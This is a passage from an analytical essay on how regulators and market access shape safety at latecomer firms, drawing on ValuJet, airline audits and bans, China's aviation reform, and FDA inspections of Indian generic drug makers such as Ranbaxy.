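- SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the generators properly.
- ValuJet failed to oversee its contractor's maintenance, training and handling of hazardous materials.
- The FAA had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in cargo holds of that type.

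The NTSB concluded that a smoke or fire alarm would have given the pilots more time to land. The FAA had also failed to respond adequately to earlier fires involving oxygen generators. These failures put established airlines at risk too, so ValuJet's newness was not the only cause of the crash.

ValuJet itself is an example of adopting a safety practice only on paper. The airline had a policy of carrying no hazardous materials, but it had not made sure that its staff and its contractors' staff knew about it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*, the NTSB says that SabreTech might not have mishandled the shipment if ValuJet had ensured that its workers had the right training. The investigators' findings don't show that ValuJet left out the training deliberately. The airline had grown more than twentyfold in two years and may have lost track of who had been told what.

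The FAA had plenty of warning about ValuJet. GAO reports that inspectors found 35 violations at the airline in October 1994, including more than 140 flights by an aircraft with a leaking hydraulic line. The two most serious violations led to a fine of $8,500. In a second detailed inspection, in September 1995, inspectors found 58 violations. One was that ValuJet had no programme for continually checking whether its maintenance worked, so it had skipped that practice outright. Through 1994, the FAA had inspected ValuJet only about a third as often as new large airlines in general, although ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above their average.

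In February 1996 the FAA began a special review of ValuJet, and on 6 May, five days before the crash, a preliminary report listed 130 findings. The airline kept flying until June, when it suspended operations under an agreement with the FAA after a further 30 days of intensive inspection. It resumed on 30 September with a much smaller fleet.

### Inspection after the crash

That September an internal FAA review recommended closer surveillance of new airlines for at least their first five years. By February 1997 the agency had a national team to help its local offices certify new airlines and review them during their first year, according to GAO.

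The FAA made a broader change in October 1998, when it introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System. Under the old method, individual inspectors made thousands of spot checks and reported no problems in 96% of them. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) describes the new method, in which a team plans the inspections for each airline and works from standard checklists. Some inspections check whether the airline has written procedures and clear lines of responsibility for safety, and others check whether its staff follow those procedures in practice. Inspectors using this method could in principle have discovered that ValuJet's workers didn't know its policy on hazardous materials.

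But the FAA began with the ten largest passenger airlines. It had also planned customised inspections for newly certified carriers, but in June 1999 the system still covered only those ten. The FAA had introduced it in a hurry, and inspectors lacked clear guidance and adequate technical training. Managers agreed not to add more airlines until they had fixed these problems. By 2005, according to another of GAO's *Aviation Safety* reports, teams were also using data to plan inspections of the newer and smaller airlines, but the FAA had not fully implemented the new approach for them.

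## Market access and foreign help: airlines of late-developing countries

New American airlines had to satisfy the FAA, an experienced regulator, before they could fly. An airline in a late-developing country answers first to its own government, whose aviation authority may be as inexperienced as the airline. Foreign governments cannot run that authority, but they can refuse to let the country's airlines land.

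Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, an airline needs a member country's permission to fly scheduled services there. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, sets common safety standards under the treaty and audits how well governments enforce them. ICAO cannot bar airlines from a market, but the United States and the European Union can bar them from their own, and both restrict airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO's standards.

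### Audits, ratings and bans

ICAO audits eight "critical elements" of a country's safety oversight, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025). Five are the means to regulate: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are the authority's tasks of licensing airlines and crews, inspecting them, and making them fix the problems that inspectors find. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, and each unsatisfactory answer lowers the country's score.

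The average score in 2022–24 was about 69%. Countries did worst at resolving known safety problems (57%), followed by inspection and staff qualifications (63% each). They scored higher on their laws and regulations. This pattern is consistent with some governments adopting ICAO's standards mainly on paper, although a poor country may simply lack the money to hire inspectors. When a country corrects a fault in its laws or written procedures, ICAO can confirm the change from its headquarters, but it sends a team to check most other corrections.

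The American rating uses the same eight elements. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, which began in 1992, a small team of inspectors and a lawyer typically spend a week with a country's aviation authority. A country that meets ICAO's standards on all eight elements gets a Category 1 rating, and one that fails on any of them gets Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't expand them, and airlines that don't yet fly there can't start. The same limits apply to code-shares, in which an airline sells seats on a partner's flights. The FAA gave Malaysia a Category 2 rating after an assessment in April 2019, which limited Malaysian airlines to their existing American flights. Airlines with an established American network lose little under these rules, so the penalty falls hardest on latecomers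 that hope to build one.

The FAA rates a country's aviation regulator rather than inspecting its airlines. The government must show that it can supervise the whole industry, so an airline cannot win access just by keeping a few well-maintained planes for the American route. But a careful airline can lose access because of its government's failings. The assessment does not cover airports or air traffic control.

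The European Commission published its first list of banned airlines in March 2006, after a series of crashes in the early 2000s killed European citizens on airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. According to the Commission, investigators found inadequate safety oversight by airlines and authorities in all these crashes (Pierobon 2016). Listed airlines may not fly to, from or over the European Union, although some face only partial restrictions. The Commission can also list airlines that have never flown to Europe, as a warning to travellers elsewhere.

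The European list bans airlines for their regulators' failings as well as their own. Of the 129 airlines on it in December 2024, 100 came from 15 countries whose authorities did not supervise them adequately, according to the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024). The other 29, including 22 Russian airlines, had serious safety deficiencies of their own.

### Whether the pressure prevents accidents

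The European Commission has called its list of banned airlines "an efficient dissuasive measure" (AeroSafety World, 2010), but it was judging its own policy. The ban gave Indonesia a reason to improve its oversight, and it did. Its rank in ICAO's audits rose from 151st to 55th before it left the list, according to Airport Technology. The rank measures compliance with ICAO's standards, not how many planes crash.

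ICAO has reported that countries with higher audit scores tend to have lower accident rates. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO had audited 93% of its members by the end of 2010, and airlines from those countries carried 99% of the world's air traffic. The correlation therefore isn't limited to a few countries. But rich countries tend to have better regulators as well as newer planes and better airports, and the correlation doesn't show which of these prevents accidents.

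A search of the research literature found no study of the effect of the audits, ratings or bans on accidents. Such a study would be difficult because accidents also affect ratings. In 2020 the FAA downgraded Pakistan after a crash in Karachi killed 97 of the 99 people on board, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Pakistan's Safety Rating* reports. Fatal crashes are rare, so a country that has just had one will probably have a better record over the next few years whatever its government does. Comparing countries that narrowly failed an assessment with countries that narrowly passed would be fairer, but there would be few such countries and few crashes among them.

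The nearest evidence is *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), a study of airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Airlines from countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure had better safety records. The study controlled for the airlines' finances, so the result is not just due to profitable airlines being safer. Foreign pressure is meant to produce good regulators, and the study supports the idea that such regulators prevent accidents, but it doesn't show how often the pressure produces them.

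### Three groups of countries

Arnold Barnett and Higgins, who also compared new and old American airlines, found that in 1977–86 the flag carriers of communist and developing countries had eight times the death risk per flight of those from rich countries. Economic growth did not immediately close the gap. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang estimated the risk in 1987–96 at 1 in 700,000 flights for six fast-growing Asian economies, including South Korea and Singapore. That was not clearly better than the 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 500,000 for developing countries as a whole.

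Barnett's later studies divide countries into three groups. The leading group is countries that have long been rich, such as the United States and Japan. The middle group includes newly rich countries such as South Korea and industrialising ones such as India and Brazil. All other countries are in the third group.

He uses two measures: the death risk per flight, as in the American comparison, and the risk per boarding, which is passengers killed divided by passengers carried. The two can differ a lot. In 2008–17, planes that had fatal accidents carried an average of 62 passengers, against 102 on all flights, so the risk per boarding was lower than the death risk per flight. Figures in the table are therefore comparable only with others that use the same measure.

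| Period | Measure | China's group | Leading group | Middle group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–07 | Per flight | Middle | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–12 | Per flight | Middle | About 1 in 20 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 2008–17 | Per flight | Middle | 1 in 21.6 million | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–17 | Per boarding | Middle | 1 in 28.8 million | 1 in 10.9 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
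| 2008–17 | Per boarding | Leading | 1 in 33.2 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2018–22 | Per boarding | Leading | About 1 in 80 million | About 1 in 80 million | About 1 in 2.2 million |

The figures for 2000–07 come from Barnett's *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (2010), those for 2008–12 from his *Moving Up* (2013), those for 2008–17 from a later talk by him, and those for 2018–22 from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Two entries are calculated from published ratios. The middle group's risk in 2008–12 was 3.0 times the leading group's, and the third group's risk in 2018–22 was 36.5 times the leading group's. Barnett moved China and Eastern Europe into the leading group when he found that their records were much better than those of their old groups, so 2008–17 has two rows per boarding.

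The middle group cut its risk per flight by more than two-thirds between 2000–07 and 2008–12, which undermined a cultural explanation for its lag. In 2010 Barnett had wondered whether the group lagged because its cultures had not changed along with its economies. For instance, co-pilots who defer strongly to authority may hesitate to challenge a captain. In 2013 he warned against such explanations, because the gap had become small enough to be due to chance. South Korean airlines, to which this theory is often applied, had no passenger deaths in 2008–12.

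Whether the third group improved depends on the measure. Its risk per boarding fell from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in 2008–17, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. Its risk per flight barely changed over roughly the same years, perhaps because its crashes increasingly involved small planes. Barnett concluded in 2020 that even in risk per boarding, the group had not gained on other countries, although it had the most room to improve.

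The middle group appeared to have caught up with the leading group by 2018–22 only because of one crash. Of the 153 passengers who died in the two groups in that period, 123 were killed in the 2022 crash of a China Eastern flight, and China was by then in the leading group. Without that crash, the leading group's risk would have been below 1 in 400 million, at most a fifth of the middle group's.

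Two crashes since then have ended the tie. A Jeju Air plane crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024, killing 179 people, and an Air India plane crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing all but one of the 242 on board. Both countries belong to the middle group, and about 400 of those killed in the two crashes were passengers. Airline Ratings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (2025) gives ICAO's worldwide count for 2024 as 296 deaths, most of which were in the Jeju Air crash.

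The middle group had at most 30 passenger deaths in 2018–22, so a risk of 1 in 80 million per boarding implies at most 2.4 billion boardings. If it has twice that many boardings in 2023–27, these two crashes alone will put its risk at roughly 1 in 12 million. That would be better than in 2008–17 but far worse than in 2018–22. The middle group also came close to the leading group in 2008–12, with a risk of 1 in 16 million against 1 in 18 million, but over the whole decade to 2017 its risk was more than twice as high. The middle group has become much safer since 2000, but it has not reliably matched the leaders.

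### Shared routes

These averages compare airlines that fly in very different places. On routes between rich and developing countries, such as Paris to Karachi, airlines from both groups of countries use the same airports. Barnett's *Is It Safe?* compared the two kinds of airline on such routes in 2000–04 and found the same death risk for both, 1 in 1.5 million flights.

Competition might explain this, because passengers on such a route can choose a foreign airline, so an airline from a developing country may assign its best crews and planes to it. Foreign regulators also watch these flights more closely than domestic ones. Alternatively, the danger may come from poor air traffic control, badly equipped airports, mountains or storms along the route, which threaten every airline that flies it.

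If competition is the explanation, airlines from developing countries should be much safer on shared routes than on their other flights. If the route is the explanation, airlines from rich countries should be much less safe on shared routes than elsewhere. Barnett's figures for 2000–05, in *World Airline Safety*, support the second explanation. Airlines from rich countries had a risk of 1 in 13 million on all their flights but 1 in 1.5 million on shared routes, while airlines from developing countries had a risk of 1 in 1.5 million both overall and on shared routes.

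Barnett's data imply the equivalent of only four or five crashes without survivors on these routes in the six years, divided between the two groups of airlines, so one crash more or less would change the comparison. But the pattern also appears in the larger data for 1987–96, where Barnett and Wang found a risk of about 1 in 600,000 flights for each group. Airlines from rich countries made about 2.5 million flights on shared routes in that decade. If their risk had been the same as on international flights between rich countries, 1 in 5 million, they would have had the equivalent of half a crash. They had the equivalent of four, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

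Competition may still have had a small effect. In 1987–96, airlines from developing countries were somewhat safer on shared routes than on international flights within the developing world, where their risk was 1 in 400,000. Oster, Strong and Zorn found in *Aviation safety in the age of liberalization* that safety improved after countries opened their airline markets to competition, especially on scheduled flights. Competition may not have been the cause, since safety was improving almost everywhere in those decades. But there is little sign that it generally made airlines skimp on safety.

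If much of the danger comes from the route, the differences between the three groups make latecomer airlines look worse run than they are, and market access can achieve less. Closing the American market puts pressure on the authority that supervises airlines, but the American rating does not cover airports or air traffic control. ICAO audits both but cannot penalise a country that fails.

### China's reform

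China is the strongest case of a latecomer overtaking the countries it learned from. Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul* describes how foreign governments and companies pressed and helped China for years before its air safety improved.

Chinese air travel grew rapidly in the 1990s, and the country's aviation rules did not keep pace. After a series of fatal crashes between 1990 and 2002, Chinese airlines had a reputation for being among the most dangerous in the world.

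From the mid-1990s, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA trained Chinese pilots, air traffic controllers and operations staff for free, and helped officials rewrite the rules. The manufacturers feared that crashes would eventually slow the industry's growth and their own sales. The Chinese authorities welcomed the FAA's help partly because the FAA could stop Chinese airlines from landing in the United States. China had cheap access to the incumbents' practices and risked losing a valuable market, but its crash rate remained high through the late 1990s.

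In 2002 China's leadership put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the civil aviation agency and held him personally responsible for meeting safety goals, with the 2008 Beijing Olympics as the deadline. He could shut down airlines that broke the rules and fire regulators who didn't enforce them.

Yang also expanded foreign help. Chinese airline managers, traffic controllers and regulators went to learn from their counterparts in America and Europe, and foreign parts makers advised Chinese airlines through a formal channel. He gave foreign investigators access to crash sites and let the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, audit Chinese airlines and publish the results. Outsiders could then compare what the airlines did with what their rules required.

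Barnett puts the death risk on Chinese airlines in 2008–17 at 1 in 79.6 million boardings, about a third of the risk in countries that have long been rich. The rest of China's old group had a risk of 1 in 7.4 million, more than ten times as high as China's. Better aircraft technology and the general rise in safety can't easily explain such a large difference, since other countries in the group benefited from them too.

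The evidence that Yang's reform caused the improvement is weaker. Fuller's account is a short blog post arguing that countries should copy good rules from abroad, and it cites a *Wall Street Journal* article for the details. The agency changed several things at once, so we cannot separate the effects of the audits, the exchanges and the threat of closure. A single crash can also quickly change a record with so few deaths, as happened in 2022. Still, the timing suggests that training and the threat of losing the American market were not enough until someone in China had both the power and a personal reason to enforce the rules.

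### The 737 MAX

By 2019 China no longer waited for the FAA before grounding a plane. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. It was the model's second fatal crash in five months, after one in Indonesia. The next day China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to ground all 96 of their MAX 8s, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019).

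The FAA at first affirmed that the plane was airworthy, but grounded it on 13 March. By then, regulators in Indonesia, Singapore, India, the European Union, Canada and several other places had followed China's lead, according to Business Travel News' *Feng Zhenglin*. This surprised people in the industry because China had usually followed the FAA, which knew Boeing best, according to the Gulf Times.

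The United States and China were in a trade dispute at the time, and some observers wondered whether politics had influenced the decision. China's regulator cited the similarity between the two crashes, which was a good safety reason. Quartz's *China has been building its aviation prowess for decades* reports that investigators had linked both crashes to an automated system that Boeing had added without initially telling pilots or training them to use it. Boeing, the incumbent that had helped train China's pilots, had been racing to produce an alternative to Airbus's A320neo.

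## Inspection of exporters: generic drug makers in India and elsewhere

The United States rates foreign aviation regulators, so an airline can lose access to the US because of its government's failings. Countries that import drugs assess individual factories instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants abroad and can block the products of any plant that fails.

India is a good place to see what such inspections achieve because its drug makers face stricter checks in some markets than in others. They supply nearly half of the generic prescriptions filled in the United States, according to ScienceAlert. They also sell at home and in African countries whose regulators check much less.

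### What a generic maker must show

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that another company developed. In the United States, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets generic drug makers skip the large clinical trials that the original needed. The generic must have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form (such as a tablet) and route of administration.

A generic drug must also be bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to about the same extent. In the usual test, volunteers take both drugs, and researchers measure the peak concentration in their blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy to the original must lie between 80% and 125%. A copy whose actual exposure was only 80% of the original's would pass at most one time in twenty.

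Bioequivalence tests cover only a few batches. Good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for making, testing, storing and documenting drugs, is supposed to keep later batches the same. Staff must check ingredients, follow written procedures, investigate failures and store samples at controlled temperature and humidity to see how long the drug lasts. American law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker broke these rules, regardless of what the pill contains, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* explains.

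A buyer can't see whether a plant followed the rules. Ball (2025) points out in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that two companies can make the same drug with very different staff, equipment and raw materials, and that virtually nobody in the supply chain can tell the two products apart. Buyers therefore choose by price, and the careful company has higher costs without selling more.

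The FDA can't easily tell either, because it relies on data from the applicant and doesn't routinely test generic drugs. European regulators do test them, through a network of official laboratories that can take samples at any time, according to an article by Schulman and Kellermann attached to Clark-Joseph's *Poisoned Pills* (2026). Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure, a company that sells drug testing and so has an interest in finding problems. Valisure tested 25 drugs from 359 suppliers for the American military. It gave 15% of suppliers the worst rating and found no correlation between price and quality.

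The rules also reward speed. The first company to challenge a patent successfully gets six months of exclusive generic sales, at up to 80% of the brand's price. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) reports that the price falls to about 5% once other generic makers enter. Executives used to camp in the FDA's car park to file first. Generic makers therefore have reason to hurry their tests before approval and to cut manufacturing costs afterwards.

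### How the FDA inspects a plant abroad

Inspectors visit the plant, examine its records and equipment, and write down any violations. The FDA then classifies the inspection as no action indicated, voluntary action indicated or, most seriously, official action indicated (Emergo by UL, *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections*). The FDA can send a warning letter, stop reviewing new drugs from the plant or issue an import alert, which keeps the plant's products out of the country.

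American plants generally get no warning of an inspection, while foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to RAPS's *Lawmakers voice concerns*. The notice gives inspectors time to get visas and arrange travel, but it also gives companies time to clean up, train staff in what to say or rewrite their records. When Eban investigated the system, inspections abroad could also last less than a week, compared with up to six weeks in the United States.

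GAO reported in 2022 that the FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign plants in the previous five years, a period that included the pandemic.

The FDA first tried unannounced inspections in India and China in 2014, stopped in 2015 and restarted the pilot in 2021, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). By May 2024, 94 of the new pilot's 114 inspections in India and 16 of its 28 in China had been unannounced (NSF's *US FDA expanded use of unannounced inspections outside of the USA*, 2025).

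Ball and three colleagues used the Indian pilot to estimate how much inspectors had missed by announcing their visits. They compared the results of unannounced visits with those of earlier, announced visits to the same plants. The odds of the worst rating were almost 3.5 times as high without notice. At that ratio, if 11% of plants would get the worst rating with notice, about 30% would get it without notice.

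Comparing each plant with itself removes lasting differences between plants, so this is better evidence than a comparison of countries. But the unannounced visits all came later, and quality might have fallen during the pandemic, when the FDA inspected less. The result also comes from a working paper, and the true effect of advance notice could be smaller. Still, plants did so much worse in unannounced visits that the announced ones probably did not show how they normally worked.

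In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants, but it may struggle to find the inspectors. GAO's *FDA* (2026) reports that the agency had trouble recruiting, keeping and training staff even before its 2025 reorganisation.

The FDA's power to shut exporters out of the American market is also limited, because American patients need the drugs. In 2023 inspectors reported that employees of Intas Pharmaceuticals in India had poured acid over quality documents to make them unreadable. The plant was one of two suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin to the United States, and its failed inspection led to a shortage that lasted months. Schulman and Kellermann add that the FDA has sometimes let banned plants continue to ship drugs in short supply. An exporter that is hard to replace therefore has less to fear from a failed inspection than a new airline would.

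### Side effects of Indian and American generics

Inspection ratings measure whether a plant follows the rules. To find out whether patients are worse off, researchers must know which plant made each drug, but the FDA treats that information as confidential. Noh, Gray, Ball, Wright and Park found a way to identify the plants in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025).

They took the plant identifiers from a public database of drug labels and used FDA approval numbers to link each drug to the agency's adverse-event reports, in which doctors, patients and companies report harm to patients. The researchers counted only serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability and death.

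They then matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. The sample had 2,443 drugs, 1,284 from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. India made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies, and most of those from advanced economies came from the United States. The data cover drugs sold from 2009 to 2018 (Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk*, 2025).

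The Kelley School of Business reports that Indian-made drugs had 54% more serious adverse events than American-made equivalents, after adjustment for sales volume and other factors. Drugs that had been on the market for a long time accounted for the whole difference. Competition keeps lowering the prices of these drugs, so their makers have the strongest reason to buy cheaper ingredients or spend less on quality control. That pattern suggests cost-cutting after approval more than an inability to make the drugs properly.

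ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025) sets out the objections to the study from the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large companies. Adverse-event reports don't prove that a drug caused the harm, and several people may report the same event. The reports also don't include how many patients took the drug. Makers must file reports under the drug's approval number, wherever they made it, so no one can conclusively tie a report to one plant.

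The researchers adjusted for sales, which partly answers the complaint about missing patient numbers. Errors about which plant made a drug would normally make the difference between countries look smaller than it is. Ball argues that other flaws in the data should affect Indian and American drugs equally, but that isn't certain, because some patients may distrust a company they think of as foreign, and the FDA's *FYs 2013 - 2017 Regulatory Science Report* lists patients' perceptions among the possible causes of complaints about generics. But if distrust explained the result, newer Indian drugs should have looked worse too.

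Companies also differ in how honestly they report. Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, had no working patient-safety department until 2005, and its staff left complaints in boxes without passing them to the FDA. Such underreporting makes a bad manufacturer look safer than it is. The 54% figure is therefore rough and could be too high or too low, but there is fairly good evidence that older Indian generics had a worse record in those years.

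The alliance also replied that Indian plants face more scrutiny than most because regulators from Europe, Britain, Australia, Brazil and Canada inspect them as well. It attributed low Indian prices to large automated plants, cheaper labour and in-house production of ingredients (Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region dependent*). It also pointed out that the share of FDA inspections of Indian companies that ended in the worst rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, when the worldwide figure was 14%.

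This is the industry's best evidence that it has improved since the study period. The starting year may exaggerate the progress, since the FDA began unannounced inspections in 2014 and these probably find more violations. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, told ThePrint that the study covered one of the industry's worst periods. He also said nobody could be sure things had improved, because the pandemic had disrupted inspections.

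### Ranbaxy

Thakur had reason to doubt official inspections. Ranbaxy, the first foreign generic maker to sell in the United States, satisfied the FDA for years with documents that did not accurately describe its drugs.

Ranbaxy's fraud began to come out in 2004, when the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta, an Indian laboratory that the company had hired to test its AIDS drugs. Results from different patients were identical. Vimta later said that it had carried out the studies as required and had not known where Ranbaxy would submit them. Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Thakur to check the company's data for every drug and market.

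Kumar told a committee of the board that Ranbaxy had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. In Brazil, it had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved since 2000. Kumar proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The board did not back him, and he resigned within two days.

The American applications were false in subtler ways. The FDA required companies to test large trial batches to show they could make the drug on a commercial scale. According to Eban's sources, Ranbaxy sometimes tested small laboratory batches and described them as large ones. In some bioequivalence tests it used the brand-name drug in place of its own. One of its American executives became suspicious because the blood-concentration curves for the generic and the brand-name drug matched too closely.

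Ranbaxy later admitted to faking the dates of stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its strength and purity. Technicians should have tested samples months apart, but they sometimes did all the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, weeks or months after the dates the company reported. Some samples had been kept in an ordinary refrigerator, where a drug may last longer than on a warm shelf. The company also kept selling one acne drug in the United States for 13 months after a batch had failed a test.

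Ignorance can't explain this, because consultants had told Ranbaxy about violations of good manufacturing practice in 2003 and 2005. It might explain what happened at ValuJet, where managers may have lost track of who had been trained. Ranbaxy had the procedures and certificates of a good manufacturer, but Thakur's team heard that staff had once forged a procedure and aged the paper overnight in a steam room.

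The people who objected had come from incumbents. Kumar had worked at GlaxoSmithKline, Thakur at Bristol-Myers Squibb, and the American executive who was suspicious at Wyeth and AstraZeneca. They brought their professional standards with them, as DiMaggio and Powell would have expected, but they couldn't impose them on managers who saw regulation as an obstacle. Those standards had an effect only when Thakur took what he knew to the FDA.

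Thakur resigned in April 2005 and wrote to regulators under a false name that August. The FDA had inspected Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and found no problems. It returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information, after giving the company almost three months' notice. Thakur warned that senior managers were at the plants preparing documents. The inspectors still found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that nobody had logged some unlabelled drug samples. They found these problems because they knew where to look, so even an unannounced visit may miss fraud if inspectors have no such help.

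The FDA stopped considering new drugs from the Paonta Sahib plant in 2006, but didn't block imports from it and a second plant, Dewas, until 2008. A 2012 court settlement required Ranbaxy to use outside auditors, set up an office to check the reliability of its data, and withdraw any application that contained false data, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

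In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Three were drug law violations, for selling adulterated drugs and failing to report in time that batches had failed tests, and four were for lying to the FDA. The company paid a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. The $500 million total was then the largest drug-safety settlement with a generic maker (HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Prosecutors charged no executives, and Thakur received about $48.6 million as the whistleblower.

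Nobody knows how many patients the drugs harmed, partly because patients whose medicine doesn't work usually blame the illness. The federal case did not allege that the drugs had harmed anyone, according to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*.

The penalty was large, but Ranbaxy kept most of what it stood to lose. In November 2011 the FDA let it keep the exclusive right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug taken by tens of millions of Americans. Ranbaxy sold $600 million worth in six months. In the earlier calculation, paper adoption was profitable because a company was unlikely to lose its market, and Ranbaxy kept part of its market even after being caught.

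The settlement did not quickly fix Ranbaxy's factories either. The FDA barred drugs from two more of its plants, at Mohali in September 2013 and at Toansa in January 2014, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. Sun Pharma, which took over Ranbaxy, got permission to resume operations at Mohali in 2017 but received a new letter about violations there in 2023.

### Different drugs for different buyers

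If market access makes exporters careful, they should take less care over drugs for countries that don't check, and Ranbaxy did. Thakur says a company official told him that it took the greatest liberties where regulation was weakest, although the official disputes parts of Thakur's account. Kumar's presentation reported that the company had not tested its drugs for Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda and several other countries at all, and had invented the data.

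One company's documents can't show how common this was. To look for a wider pattern, Bate, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Poor-Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, bought 1,470 samples of antibiotics and tuberculosis drugs labelled as Indian-made. The samples came from pharmacies in 22 cities in Africa, India and five middle-income countries elsewhere, between 2009 and 2012. They checked whether each sample contained roughly the right amount of the right active ingredient.

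Overall, 10.9% failed. The failure rate was 16.3% in Africa, 9% in India and 4.8% in the other five countries (China, Brazil, Russia, Turkey and Thailand), according to BioSpectrum's *Industry protests against smear campaign* (2014). Most failures contained the correct ingredient but too little of it. These underdosed drugs were most common among products sold in Africa without registration.

The pattern remained when Bate and colleagues compared the same company's version of the same drug in different places, so Africa buying from worse companies doesn't fully explain it. They concluded that Indian manufacturers, or the traders who export for them, probably vary quality by destination.

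Indian industry groups and officials attacked an early version of the study. They said the researchers had not confirmed with the manufacturers that the samples were genuine, and had used a cheap portable test that can't determine whether a drug meets its specification. Outside Africa and India, the researchers had tested only one drug, ciprofloxacin, so the low failure rate there isn't comparable with the others. Heat and poor storage might also have spoiled the African samples.

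Storage is the easiest of these explanations to test. In a larger set of ciprofloxacin samples, Bate and his co-authors looked at versions approved by at least one strict regulator, such as the FDA. They reported on VoxEU that every such sample containing any of the correct ingredient passed the basic test, whether it came from Africa or elsewhere. If African heat were the main problem, some of the African samples should have failed.

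The possibility that the pills were counterfeit is harder to dismiss. A counterfeiter would probably leave out the expensive ingredient altogether, so an underdosed pill looks more like the work of a careless or dishonest manufacturer. But underdosing can't prove who made any given pill. The evidence from pharmacies suggests that manufacturers made substandard pills, and Ranbaxy's internal documents show that at least one large company did.

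### WHO prequalification

A poor country can get some of the benefits of a strict regulator without having one. Since 2001 WHO has run a prequalification programme for medicines. Its experts review a medicine's data and inspect the plant that makes it and the laboratories that tested it. United Nations agencies and international donors use the list of prequalified medicines when they buy drugs for poor countries.

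Prequalification is a condition of market access, but it also creates a market. An Indian company that makes an HIV drug to the WHO standard can sell it in dozens of countries where donors pay for it, so the company gains from meeting that standard even where the local regulator would have accepted a lower one. The ciprofloxacin results support the idea behind prequalification, since drugs in African pharmacies that had passed a strict review tested well.

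Ranbaxy was a hard case for the programme. WHO's inspection of Vimta exposed the false AIDS-drug data, and Ranbaxy withdrew seven drugs from the list in November 2004. Two months later, its HIV project manager wrote in an internal email that the company had been "reasonably successful" at keeping WHO from looking closely at its stability data. WHO restored Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs to the list in August 2005, the same month Thakur began writing to regulators.

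The programme also mainly covers medicines that donors buy, such as those for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. It does not cover the cough syrup that ordinary pharmacies sell for children.

### Cough syrup and India's home market

In 2022 about 70 children in The Gambia died of acute kidney injury. WHO linked the deaths to four syrups from an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, that contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. These toxic industrial chemicals can get into medicine when a manufacturer uses a contaminated solvent, or a cheap one with a false label. Good manufacturing practice requires manufacturers to test each incoming ingredient, which would detect these chemicals. India's government replied that its own tests of samples of the same products found no contamination. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the syrups when they arrived.

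Investigators linked deaths in 2022 and 2023 to Indian-made medicines. The deaths raised wider questions about the quality of India's exports, according to *Quality, trust, and trade* (2026), a study of India's drug trade with Africa. From June 2023 India required exporters of cough syrup to have samples tested at an approved laboratory before shipment, but the rule did not apply to syrup sold in India.

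In September and October 2025 more than 20 children died in Madhya Pradesh, most of them after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup from a small company in Tamil Nadu. The state's laboratory found 48.6% diethylene glycol in a sample, almost 500 times the permitted 0.1%. People noticed these poisonings because many children in one area fell ill in the same way within weeks.

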